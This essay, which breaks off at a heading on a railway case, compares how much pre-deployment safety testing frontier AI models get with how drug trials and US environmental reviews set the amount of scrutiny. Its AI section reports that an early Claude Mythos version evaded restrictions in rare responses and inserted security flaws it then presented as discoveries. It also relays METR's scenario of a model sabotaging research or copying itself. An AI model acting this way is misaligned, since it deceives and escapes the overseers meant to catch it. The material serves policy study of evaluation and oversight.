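# Who should decide how much pre-deployment safety testing a frontier AI model receives

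## The decisions behind the amount of testing, and who can make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. In pre-deployment testing, a developer checks what dangerous things the model can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards work before releasing it. Testers could nearly always run more trials or look for another danger, but every extra week delays the release and gives competitors time to catch up, so someone has to decide how much testing is enough. Public authorities have a large say in that decision for new drugs and passenger aircraft, whereas frontier AI developers have mostly decided for themselves, although governments have begun to get involved.

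### What testing consists of

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the range of tests. (Anthropic is the US company behind the Claude models, and a system card is a developer's report on its tests.) The card covers seven areas: catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons; hacking ability; responses to harmful requests; safety when the model carries out computer tasks by itself; alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intended); the model's possible welfare; and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and brought in outside evaluators for some.

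Testing methods vary a lot. In an automated evaluation, a program gives the model a set of questions or tasks and scores the results. In red teaming, specialists try to make the model misbehave. In an uplift trial, people attempt a risky task with and without the model, and the testers compare how far each group gets. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such trial for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The trial compared people writing virology protocols with the new model, with an older model and with no model. The testers used a "helpful-only" version, one without safeguards, because when a model refuses to answer, testers can't tell whether it could have.

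"More testing" can mean several things, most obviously more time. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) contrast the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations with the single week that outside evaluators got for two Claude models in 2025. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design a new test or rerun one that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. But longer testing may delay the release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that the evaluators end up studying a different model from the one the public gets.

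More trials matter most when the bad behaviour is rare. If a behaviour turns up once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about nine times in ten. Rates this low occur in practice. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos Preview, it found that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

Testers can also try harder to draw out what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task once might manage it on the tenth attempt, or with better software tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power and weaker tools than it will have in later use, and so underestimate its abilities.

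Another decision is how much access evaluators get to the model. An evaluator with what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access makes the internals fully available. Evaluators with deeper access can find abilities that questioning alone misses, but trade secrets can also leak more easily.

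Finally, a developer could cover more dangers or use more independent testers. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies concentrate on a fairly similar set of risks, notably weapons of mass destruction, and that some harms, such as those to fundamental rights, don't show up in tests of model performance. They also cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication.

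More testing on one dimension can mean less on another, so the amount of testing doesn't fit on a single scale. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) contrasts large suites of short tasks, summed up in one score, with one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, with researchers closely reading what the model did. A developer with a fixed budget has to do less of one to do more of the other, and could reasonably call either choice more thorough.

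### Four decisions in one question

The question of how much testing a model should get combines four decisions. The first is the trigger, the rule for which models need testing at all or need deeper testing. The second is depth, in all the senses above. The third is what result is good enough for release, and the fourth is who runs the tests.

Different people can make each of these decisions. A law might specify which models need testing and leave everything else to the company. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the US regulator, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A developer can invite outside testers in and still keep the release decision to itself. At Anthropic, for example, specialists write up the findings on a model's abilities, colleagues comment, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination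 about what the findings mean for risk. So someone who learns that an outside group tested a model knows who did some of the work, but very little about how deep the testing went or what result would have stopped the release.

The depth of testing and the acceptable result also depend on each other. A rule against releasing a model with a dangerous capability is weak if nobody has specified how hard testers must look for it, because a developer could comply by testing badly.

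### Three kinds of threshold

Much of the policy debate is about thresholds, which are limits set in advance beyond which a developer must take further action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds, which suit different decisions.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶ operations and required developers of models above it to notify the government and report their red-teaming results. Training compute is a convenient trigger because it's easy to measure and developers can forecast it early. But it's a very rough guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues think it should be used only as a first filter, never to decide whether a model is safe to release.

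A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability beyond which the developer must add stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Testers can check for an ability far more easily than they can estimate a risk, so Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get hold of it, and how well prepared everyone else is.

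A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. This is the most principled kind of threshold, because it addresses what people care about and allows the same standard for cyberattacks and pandemics. But nobody can yet estimate the risks from frontier AI reliably, because there is little data from past incidents and the worst scenarios have never happened.

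Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk thresholds indirectly. The first step is to decide how much risk is acceptable. The second is to model how an ability could lead to harm, such as a terrorist group using a model's instructions to develop and release a pathogen. The third is to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, given the safeguards in place, and use that as the capability threshold. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to look at its results and then decide that they are acceptable, but it also creates a temptation to produce a low risk estimate.

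### Facts and values

Part of the question about testing is factual, namely how much evidence, and of what kind, would probably reveal that a model can cause a harm of a given size. The calculation about 1,000 runs is a small example, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's politics. But the facts can be hard to get. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling of many of its most objectively scored tests, which left the company relying on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions.

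The other part is about values, including how much harm people should tolerate in exchange for the benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be when all of these numbers are uncertain. Regulators in other industries have made very different judgments. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the accepted likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Technical differences between the activities presumably explain some of that 100,000-fold range, but probably not all of it.

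Testing can also lead to two kinds of mistake. Testers may miss a dangerous ability, so the developer releases a model it should have held back, or they may overestimate the danger, so people wait needlessly for a useful model. Charnock and colleagues argue that better access and more time can reduce both errors. But no realistic amount of testing eliminates them, so someone has to judge which is worse. A person worried about an engineered pandemic will accept a lot of needless delay to avoid one wrongful release, while someone who expects the model to speed up medical research may think the delay itself will cause deaths.

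Value judgements are easy to miss when they are expressed as technical figures. Suppose a panel of experts asks for enough trials to have a 95% chance of catching some behaviour. The panel can calculate the number of trials, but it has to choose the 95% by deciding that a 5% chance of missing the behaviour is tolerable. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit, makes a related point about thresholds, which answer the question "how safe is safe enough?" Putting them in numbers can hide how much of the answer is a value judgement.

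### Four approaches

In a developer-set approach, the company chooses the amount of testing. It knows the model best and can change the tests within days if something odd turns up. But it loses money when a release is delayed, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

In a regulator-set approach, a public authority decides. It can set the same requirements for every company, and it may have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points that companies lack. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. The main difficulty is expertise, since checking a company's risk estimate may require the regulator to produce its own.

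In an expert-set approach, a technical body, perhaps a standards organisation or a panel of evaluators, decides how much testing a model receives. This makes most sense for the factual part of the question. It's less clear why experts in testing should decide how much risk everyone else bears. The body might also lack independence, because only a handful of well-resourced organisations can evaluate frontier models rigorously.

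In a stakeholder-informed approach, whoever makes the decision first takes input from the people it affects, including people the model could harm even if they never use it. This directly addresses the value part of the decision, which is how much risk is acceptable. But few members of the public could say how many trials a hacking test needs, so someone still has to turn a view about acceptable risk into a test plan.

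These can be combined. For example, public input could inform the acceptable level of risk, experts could work out how thorough the testing needs to be to meet it, and the developer could run the tests under a regulator's supervision.

### Harm before release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, thinks it is a mistake to assume, as the discussion so far has, that release is the moment that matters. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which METR published in January 2025, points out that a powerful model can do harm while it's still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model, working as an agent on the company's own systems, could pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. Crash tests before sale work well for cars because the main danger is to the customer. METR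 instead compares AI to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security has to begin long before anyone uses the results.

Developers can use a model internally long before they release it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public announcement.

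Mythos Preview is also a useful test of METR's argument, because Anthropic did check it before widespread internal use, in a 24-hour review that was the company's first of this kind. Staff kept the model away from internal coding tools and ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Over the following weeks, the company recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In very rare cases, an early version asked to find security flaws in software inserted flaws itself and presented them as discoveries, though only inside an isolated test environment. Anthropic concluded that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which were found only through monitored internal use. Finding rare behaviours takes many transcripts, and the automated tests could not easily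 reproduce the long working sessions in which the trouble occurred.

This supports METR's view that the risk starts before release. It gives weaker support for early testing as the remedy, since the early test took place here and monitoring helped more. METR had recommended both, along with better forecasting of models' capabilities and more openness about unreleased models.

The best reply to METR is that testing before release can still prevent many harms, such as outsiders using the model for cybercrime. METR largely accepts this, calling such testing likely necessary, though insufficient by itself. Even if the tests move earlier, someone must still make the four decisions: which internal models need testing, how deeply, by whom, and what result should keep a model away from the company's own staff.

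Practice has moved somewhat toward METR's position. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice, now also address internal use. Delaney and colleagues note that the two state laws require a company to describe its approach and follow it, but set no minimum standard for that approach. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that most duties on AI developers begin when they release a model externally, whereas a pharmaceutical company must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing.

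## Drug trials: how many patients a safety claim needs

Companies have to test a new drug on people before selling it, and regulators have set numbers for how many. Those numbers come mainly from ICH E1, a 1994 international guideline. It covers drugs that patients take for more than six months, continuously or on and off, for conditions that aren't life-threatening. A company should normally give such a drug to about 1,500 people before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year.

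These numbers are about safety. The rules that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recently been changing are the separate ones for showing that a drug works.

### Who wrote the guideline

Regulators and drug companies set up the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) to reduce the differences between requirements in Europe, Japan and the United States. FDA's *Guideline on Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) lists six sponsors: a regulator and an industry federation from each region. According to FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), an expert working group developed the text, and the ICH steering committee endorsed it on October 27, 1994. In the US, the public could comment on a draft from March 1 to May 16 of that year.

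Experts mostly set this standard, with regulators and the companies they regulate negotiating the number. No patient group was among the sponsors, although the FDA said it also sought the views of consumer representatives. The guideline isn't law and doesn't bind the FDA, but a company that follows it has a good idea of what regulators in all three regions will expect.

The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) recommends that several hundred patients take the drug for six months, because most side effects first appear within a few months. It recommends that a smaller group take it for a year, because some serious side effects may appear later. But it acknowledges that little was known about how side effects depend on the length of treatment. It describes the choice of how many patients to treat for a year as "to a large extent a judgement", based on the chance of detecting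 a harm and on what was practical.

The FDA later made the count somewhat stricter. In its 2005 guidance on assessing risk before approval, it recommended counting only people who had taken more than one dose, because problems such as liver damage often don't show up after a single dose.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a drug causes some harm in a fraction *p* of patients. Each patient has a probability of 1 − *p* of escaping it, so if the patients' outcomes are independent, the probability that *n* patients all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now suppose a trial finds no cases. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a result that good would happen only 5% of the time:

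(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. The true rate could still be higher than 3/*n*, but then the company would have been lucky to see no cases. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read about an operation with a complication rate of zero, or who haven't yet had a serious complication themselves.

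| Patients treated, none harmed | Highest rate still plausible | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | E1, patients treated for a year |
| 300 to 600 | 1% to 0.5% | E1, patients treated for six months |
| 1,500 | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 | E1, all patients |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | Twice the E1 total |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | Twenty times the E1 total |

The 3% figure is in E1. It is a weak assurance. If a million people take a drug for a year after a clean trial of 100, the trial is compatible with up to 30,000 of them suffering a serious harm. Even for harms that would show up quickly among all 1,500 patients, the corresponding number is 2,000. E1 accepts this and says that companies are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A trial of 1,500 has about a 78% chance of including at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm,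 but doctors could easily attribute a single case to something else.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.6, so excluding a 1-in-1,000 harm takes around 4,600 patients instead of 3,000.

The rule also works only when the harm would almost never happen without the drug. The FDA explains that severe liver injury is so rare in most people that a few well-documented cases are alarming even without a comparison group. But some people with heart disease would die suddenly anyway, so the only way to see the drug's contribution is to compare patients who take it with similar people who don't. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway and the drug raises this to 1.2%, the extra harm is again 1 in 500, but a trial needs about 43,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level.

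Another problem, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, is that the pessimism built into the rule compounds when people combine several estimates. If none of 1,500 patients suffered any of ten feared harms, adding up ten separate bounds of 0.2% gives 2%, but applying the rule once to "any of the ten" gives 0.2%. Someone comparing two treatments could get a misleading answer by listing one treatment's harms in more detail.

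### When more or fewer patients are enough

E1 lists exceptions. Companies may need more patients if animal studies or similar drugs suggest that harms will appear late or get worse over time, or if they need to measure how often a particular rare harm occurs. They may also need more if the benefit is small or uncertain, or if only a fraction of the people treated will benefit, as with preventive treatments for healthy people. Fewer patients may be enough if few people will take the drug.

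The FDA adds that more testing may be appropriate when a safe and effective alternative already exists, and that drugs for life-threatening diseases usually need less, especially if patients have no other good option. It reasons that people should accept less uncertainty about the risks when the benefit is smaller. The statistics are the same for a cancer drug and a hay fever tablet, but a 1-in-500 chance of serious harm is much easier to accept from the cancer drug.

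E1 gives no formula for any of these adjustments, and nothing in it raises the number of patients for a drug that will have unusually many users. A company could treat the same 1,500 patients whether it expects to sell the drug to 50,000 people or 50 million.

Japan accepted between 500 and 1,500 patients because it required companies to keep monitoring the drug after approval. Japanese companies usually followed about 3,000 patients in these later surveys, which is the number the rule of three gives for a 1-in-1,000 harm. Europe let companies submit the one-year results after approval, whereas the US and Japan wanted them first. The regulators agreed on the science and on most of the numbers, but they disagreed about how much they needed to know before approving a drug.

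### The rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In August 1998, the FDA licensed the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo had developed intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

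The link to intussusception turned out to be real. By July 1999, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending use of the vaccine. Wyeth withdrew it in October. Later estimates put the risk at around one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the trials would have included about one extra case on average, even though they were several times larger than E1 suggests.

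Merck and GlaxoSmithKline were developing their own vaccines and now had to show that these didn't share the problem. By the rule of three, ruling out a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 infants takes about 30,000 vaccinated infants. Because some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, the companies also needed a placebo group of similar size.

Both companies ran trials on roughly this scale. *Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (Vesikari et al., 2006) reports on Merck's trial, which gave the vaccine to 34,035 infants and a placebo to 34,003. Within 42 days of a dose, the vaccine group had six cases of intussusception and the placebo group had five. *Safety and Efficacy of an Attenuated Vaccine against Severe Rotavirus Gastroenteritis* (Ruiz-Palacios et al., 2006) reports on GlaxoSmithKline's trial of 63,225 infants. Within 31 days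 of a dose, the vaccine group had six cases and the placebo group had seven.

These trials were large enough to make a risk as high as RotaShield's unlikely, but they couldn't show that the risk was zero. In Merck's trial, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.4 to 6.4, so the data were consistent with anything from a lower risk to one about six times as high. Monitoring after approval eventually found a small risk from the new vaccines, which the CDC puts at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 US infants. The CDC still recommends them because they prevent far more serious illness than they cause.

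The extra testing also meant a longer wait for a new vaccine. More than six years passed between RotaShield's withdrawal and the US approval of Merck's vaccine in February 2006. In the US, rotavirus killed only a few dozen children a year, so waiting for a safer vaccine was easy to defend. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar et al., 2003) estimated 440,000 deaths a year worldwide, nearly all in poor countries. For a child there, a vaccine with a 1-in-10,000 risk of a treatable bowel problem could have been well worth taking, although treatment was also harder to get. American officials were weighing the risk for American infants, but once Wyeth withdrew the vaccine, children in other countries couldn't get it either.

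### Surveillance after approval

The FDA openly relies on learning more about a drug after it goes on sale. It expects some risks to appear only when tens of thousands or even millions of people use the drug, however rigorous the earlier tests were. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and the FDA can also require a company to run further studies to keep its drug on the market.

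Reports like these can reveal an unusual harm, as they did with RotaShield, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens, because many cases go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance under which companies should therefore use the rule of three to assign a frequency to a side effect found only after approval. This can make a harm look more common than it is. If none of 1,500 trial patients had the side effect, the rule gives a frequency of 1 in 500, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

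Surveillance can replace some pre-release testing only if someone notices the harm in time and can stop it from spreading. Withdrawing a drug largely prevents further harm, since patients stop taking it. Withdrawal could not help the infants RotaShield had already harmed, and it would help much less with a product that nobody can recall, such as an AI model people have already downloaded.

### How strict the test should be for different diseases

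Regulators can also vary how convincing the evidence of benefit has to be. In a typical drug trial, the company has to show an effect at a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, so a drug with no effect would pass 2.5% of the time. With a lower threshold, fewer useless drugs pass, but more useful ones fail unless the company enlarges the trial.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the trial size and threshold that would minimise expected harm to patients, including those in the trial. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, while rejecting a useful one leaves them with the disease. The paper uses data on the burden of disease in the US to estimate how bad the second mistake is for different illnesses.

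For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between about 24% and 28%, roughly ten times as lenient as the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the usual one. On this analysis, the FDA's standard was too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, because it treated very different mistakes as equally bad.

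I think the general argument is hard to resist, but the

 exact numbers depend heavily on how many candidate drugs work in the first place. Suppose that trials detect 90% of the drugs that work. If half of all candidates work, a 25% threshold means that about 22% of approved drugs are useless. If only one candidate in ten works, the figure is about 71%, compared with 20% under the usual threshold. A lenient threshold might also encourage companies to submit weaker candidates, which would push the share of useless drugs up further.

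Still, the method makes the disagreement easier to locate. Someone who rejects the pancreatic cancer result has to say which input is wrong: the harm from side effects, the harm from the disease, or the chance that a candidate works. Doctors and statisticians can help with all three, but it is mainly for patients to decide how to weigh a month of severe side effects against a small chance of living longer.

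### Review deadlines

A regulator also needs time to study what a company submits. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to fund the FDA's reviews. In return, the FDA aims to finish most reviews by a deadline, originally 12 months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up just before FDA review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. These estimates were very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, with a confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

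FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the association was no longer statistically significant after corrections. Carpenter and his colleagues revised the data but maintained that the pattern held. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a larger set of safety outcomes and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

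None of this evidence comes from a randomised experiment. Reviewers might take longest over the drugs that worry them most, in which case those drugs would have more problems with or without a deadline. The bunching is strong evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides, but the evidence that they make its decisions worse is weaker.

Even if they do, faster reviews might be worth it. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe was 56,000 years. These findings are compatible with Carpenter's, since a deadline can cause some bad approvals and still save lives overall. It seems sensible for the length of a review to depend on how much there is to check, which also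 bears on the 30-day window for US government review of AI models.

### How patients' preferences enter the decision

Patients sometimes want a drug that regulators consider too dangerous. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, went on sale in the US in November 2004, and its makers suspended it three months later because some patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. A review of about 3,000 trial patients put the risk at roughly 1 in 1,000, at the limit of what companies are expected to find under E1. At a public meeting of FDA advisers in March 2006, patients argued that they should be allowed to take that risk, since the disease was disabling them and other drugs hadn't worked. The FDA let the drug return in June, with restricted distribution and compulsory monitoring.

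People who travel to testify at a hearing may not be typical, but surveys can reach a wider group. Researchers typically ask patients to choose between hypothetical treatments with different benefits and risks, then calculate how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. The FDA calls the results patient preference information, and in 2016 it issued guidance on how makers of medical devices can submit it voluntarily.

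In January 2015, the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant for obesity, partly because of one such survey, which it had sponsored. The implant's trial had aimed for patients with a working device to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, but the difference was only 8.5 points. The survey showed that some patients would accept the risks of surgery for that amount of weight loss.

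Patient preferences have also had a more general influence. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA defends accepting more uncertainty about drugs for severe diseases, partly on the grounds that many patients and carers have said they would accept it in return for earlier access. The FDA still makes the decision, but patients inform its view of which mistake is worse.

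This works fairly well because the people who take a drug usually get both the benefit and most of the risk. Asking only users would be harder to justify for a product that could also harm everyone else.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. For decades, the FDA usually took this to mean two well-controlled trials. Since 1997, the law has also allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results from a related disease or a good understanding of how the drug acts on the body.

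In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial would become the default. They acknowledged the statistical case for requiring two. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial but only a 0.0625% chance of passing two in a row, or about 6 in 10,000. They argued that this matters less now that companies understand much better how their drugs work, and that a second trial can't make up for a badly designed programme. A single trial can also cost between $30 million and $150 million and take years.

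Their argument is strongest for drugs with a well-understood mechanism and a large effect. They concede that the FDA may still want a second trial when the mechanism is unclear or the outcome is only an indirect sign of health. The best argument for two trials, which the FDA makes in its draft guidance, is that any one trial may have an unnoticed flaw that a second trial with a different design probably won't share.

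The change was also less abrupt than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the number of studies supporting each new drug approval declined steadily between 2016 and 2024, and that the most common number from 2017 onward was one. Prasad and Makary reply that defaults still matter, because companies had been unsure when the FDA would accept a single trial.

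The FDA has also relaxed its approach to treatments for very small groups. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance from February 23 on therapies tailored to individual patients. Makary and Prasad had outlined the idea in a 2025 journal article, which proposed that where a randomised trial isn't feasible, the FDA could rely on evidence that the treatment acted on the underlying genetic fault and that patients improved.

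The one-trial policy appeared as draft guidance in June. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas previously a company had to justify offering only one. The draft also lets the FDA accept a more lenient threshold than 2.5% after considering the consequences of each kind of mistake, including how severe the disease is and whether other treatments exist. It warns that 2.5% may be too lenient for a single trial of a drug that probably doesn't work. This reasoning is close to that of Isakov and his co-authors, but the draft doesn't include their numbers.

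The safety numbers have stayed the same. The draft refers companies back to E1 and notes that a trial large enough to show that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it's safe, so a company may need a larger trial or another one. As proof of benefit requires fewer patients, the 1,500 in E1 will more often determine how many people a company has to test.

The way the FDA made these changes has been nearly as controversial as the changes. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the one-trial policy. At a hearing in July, Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, complained that the FDA had been announcing policy in journal articles, press releases and podcasts, so researchers didn't know what the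 official rules were. She said the agency had just told her that the announcements she had asked about were not guidance and did not communicate FDA policy (DeGette, 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). She also described a gene therapy for Huntington's disease for which the FDA had reversed its position and demanded a new trial.

These disputes show a weakness of letting a regulator set the amount of testing, because a change of leadership can alter the requirement while a company is partway through meeting it. Makary resigned in May 2026. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective December 4, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported that Sara Brenner would take over. The public could comment on the June draft until September 22, and the FDA's 1998 guidance remains in place until the agency finalises the new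 one.

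## Environmental review: tiers of scrutiny and public comment on scope

Under US environmental law, officials decide project by project how much to study, whereas drug regulators settle in advance roughly how many patients a company should treat before approval. The public can also comment on what an environmental study should cover. The main law is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. It applies to federal agencies, but it also affects many private projects, because an agency has to consider the environmental effects before granting a company a permit to build a gas pipeline or mine federal land.

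### Three levels of review

The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, 2025) now provides for three levels of review, so agencies don't have to write a long report about every small decision.

A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as routine maintenance. An official checks that the proposal fits the category and that no "extraordinary circumstances" make it riskier than usual. The project can then go ahead without an environmental document.

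An environmental assessment is a short public document about a proposal that probably won't have a significant effect, or whose effects are unknown. The agency concludes either that the effects won't be significant or that it needs to do a full study.

That full study is an environmental impact statement. It has to cover the project's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including not doing the project.

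| Level | When it applies | Share of reviews | Page limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The type of action normally has no significant effect | About 95% | None | None |
| Environmental assessment | A significant effect is not foreseeable, or nobody knows | Under 5% | 75 | 1 year |
| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is foreseeable | Under 1% | 150, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects | 2 years |

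GAO, the congressional audit office, reported these shares in 2014, using estimates from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA. They are rough because agencies don't routinely count the two lower levels. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny's *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* puts the total at about 50,000 decisions a year. The council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) counts 1,903 full statements over 15 years, or about 127 a year. That would be closer to a quarter of 1% of all decisions, although the count leaves out some kinds of statement, such as supplements to earlier ones.

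### What makes an effect significant

The level of review depends mostly on whether an effect is "significant", a word that NEPA doesn't define. For decades, agencies relied on the Council's 1978 regulations. Under the old test, which the legal database Casemine reproduces, officials had to consider context and intensity. Context meant the setting. For a project at one site, effects on the local area usually mattered more than effects on the world as a whole. Intensity meant severity, including the danger to public health and whether the site had unusual features, such as historic remains, so a road could be significant if it crossed a battlefield rather than an ordinary field.

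The test set no numerical thresholds, so two careful officials could disagree about the same project. A 2020 revision replaced "context" and "intensity" with "the potentially affected environment and degree of the effects", which was no more precise.

NEPA requires more scrutiny when an agency doesn't know whether an effect is significant. Unless an exclusion applies, the agency must at least prepare an environmental assessment. But since 2023, an agency has been able to choose the level of review using existing data, even if it admits that it doesn't know something. It must do new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are reasonable.

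The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's public land, used to rule out a categorical exclusion if a project's environmental effects were highly controversial. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that it dropped this rule because people had confused controversy over a project with controversy over the size of its effects, and because a separate rule already covered effects that were highly uncertain and potentially significant. Dropping the rule seems reasonable, since opponents could otherwise trigger a longer review just by objecting loudly.

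### Scoping and the final decision

When an agency plans a full statement, it begins with a stage called scoping, in which it publishes a notice of intent and asks for comments on the alternatives, the likely impacts and any relevant studies. A resident might point out that a proposed road route floods every spring, or a fishing group might ask the agency to study a river it had overlooked. The Interior Department argues that comments are especially useful at this stage because people who live on or near the land may know things about it that nobody else does.

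Under the 1978 regulations, the agency also published a draft statement and took comments on it. It then published the final statement and waited at least 30 days before announcing its decision.

NEPA doesn't set an acceptable level of harm at any stage. The Supreme Court has held that agencies have no duty under NEPA to favour the environment, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the government's Administrative Conference (ACUS). An agency could report that a dam would destroy a rare habitat and still approve the dam. Other laws, such as those protecting endangered species, might forbid it.

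The public therefore has some influence over the depth of the study but can't decide what result is good enough. One letter containing a useful fact may change a study more than a thousand letters of protest, because comments aren't counted as votes. Requiring officials to describe the harms and alternatives in public is meant to improve their decisions. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argues that public input does improve government decisions, but this is hard to measure because nobody can observe what an agency would have decided without the comments.

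### The Uinta Basin Railway

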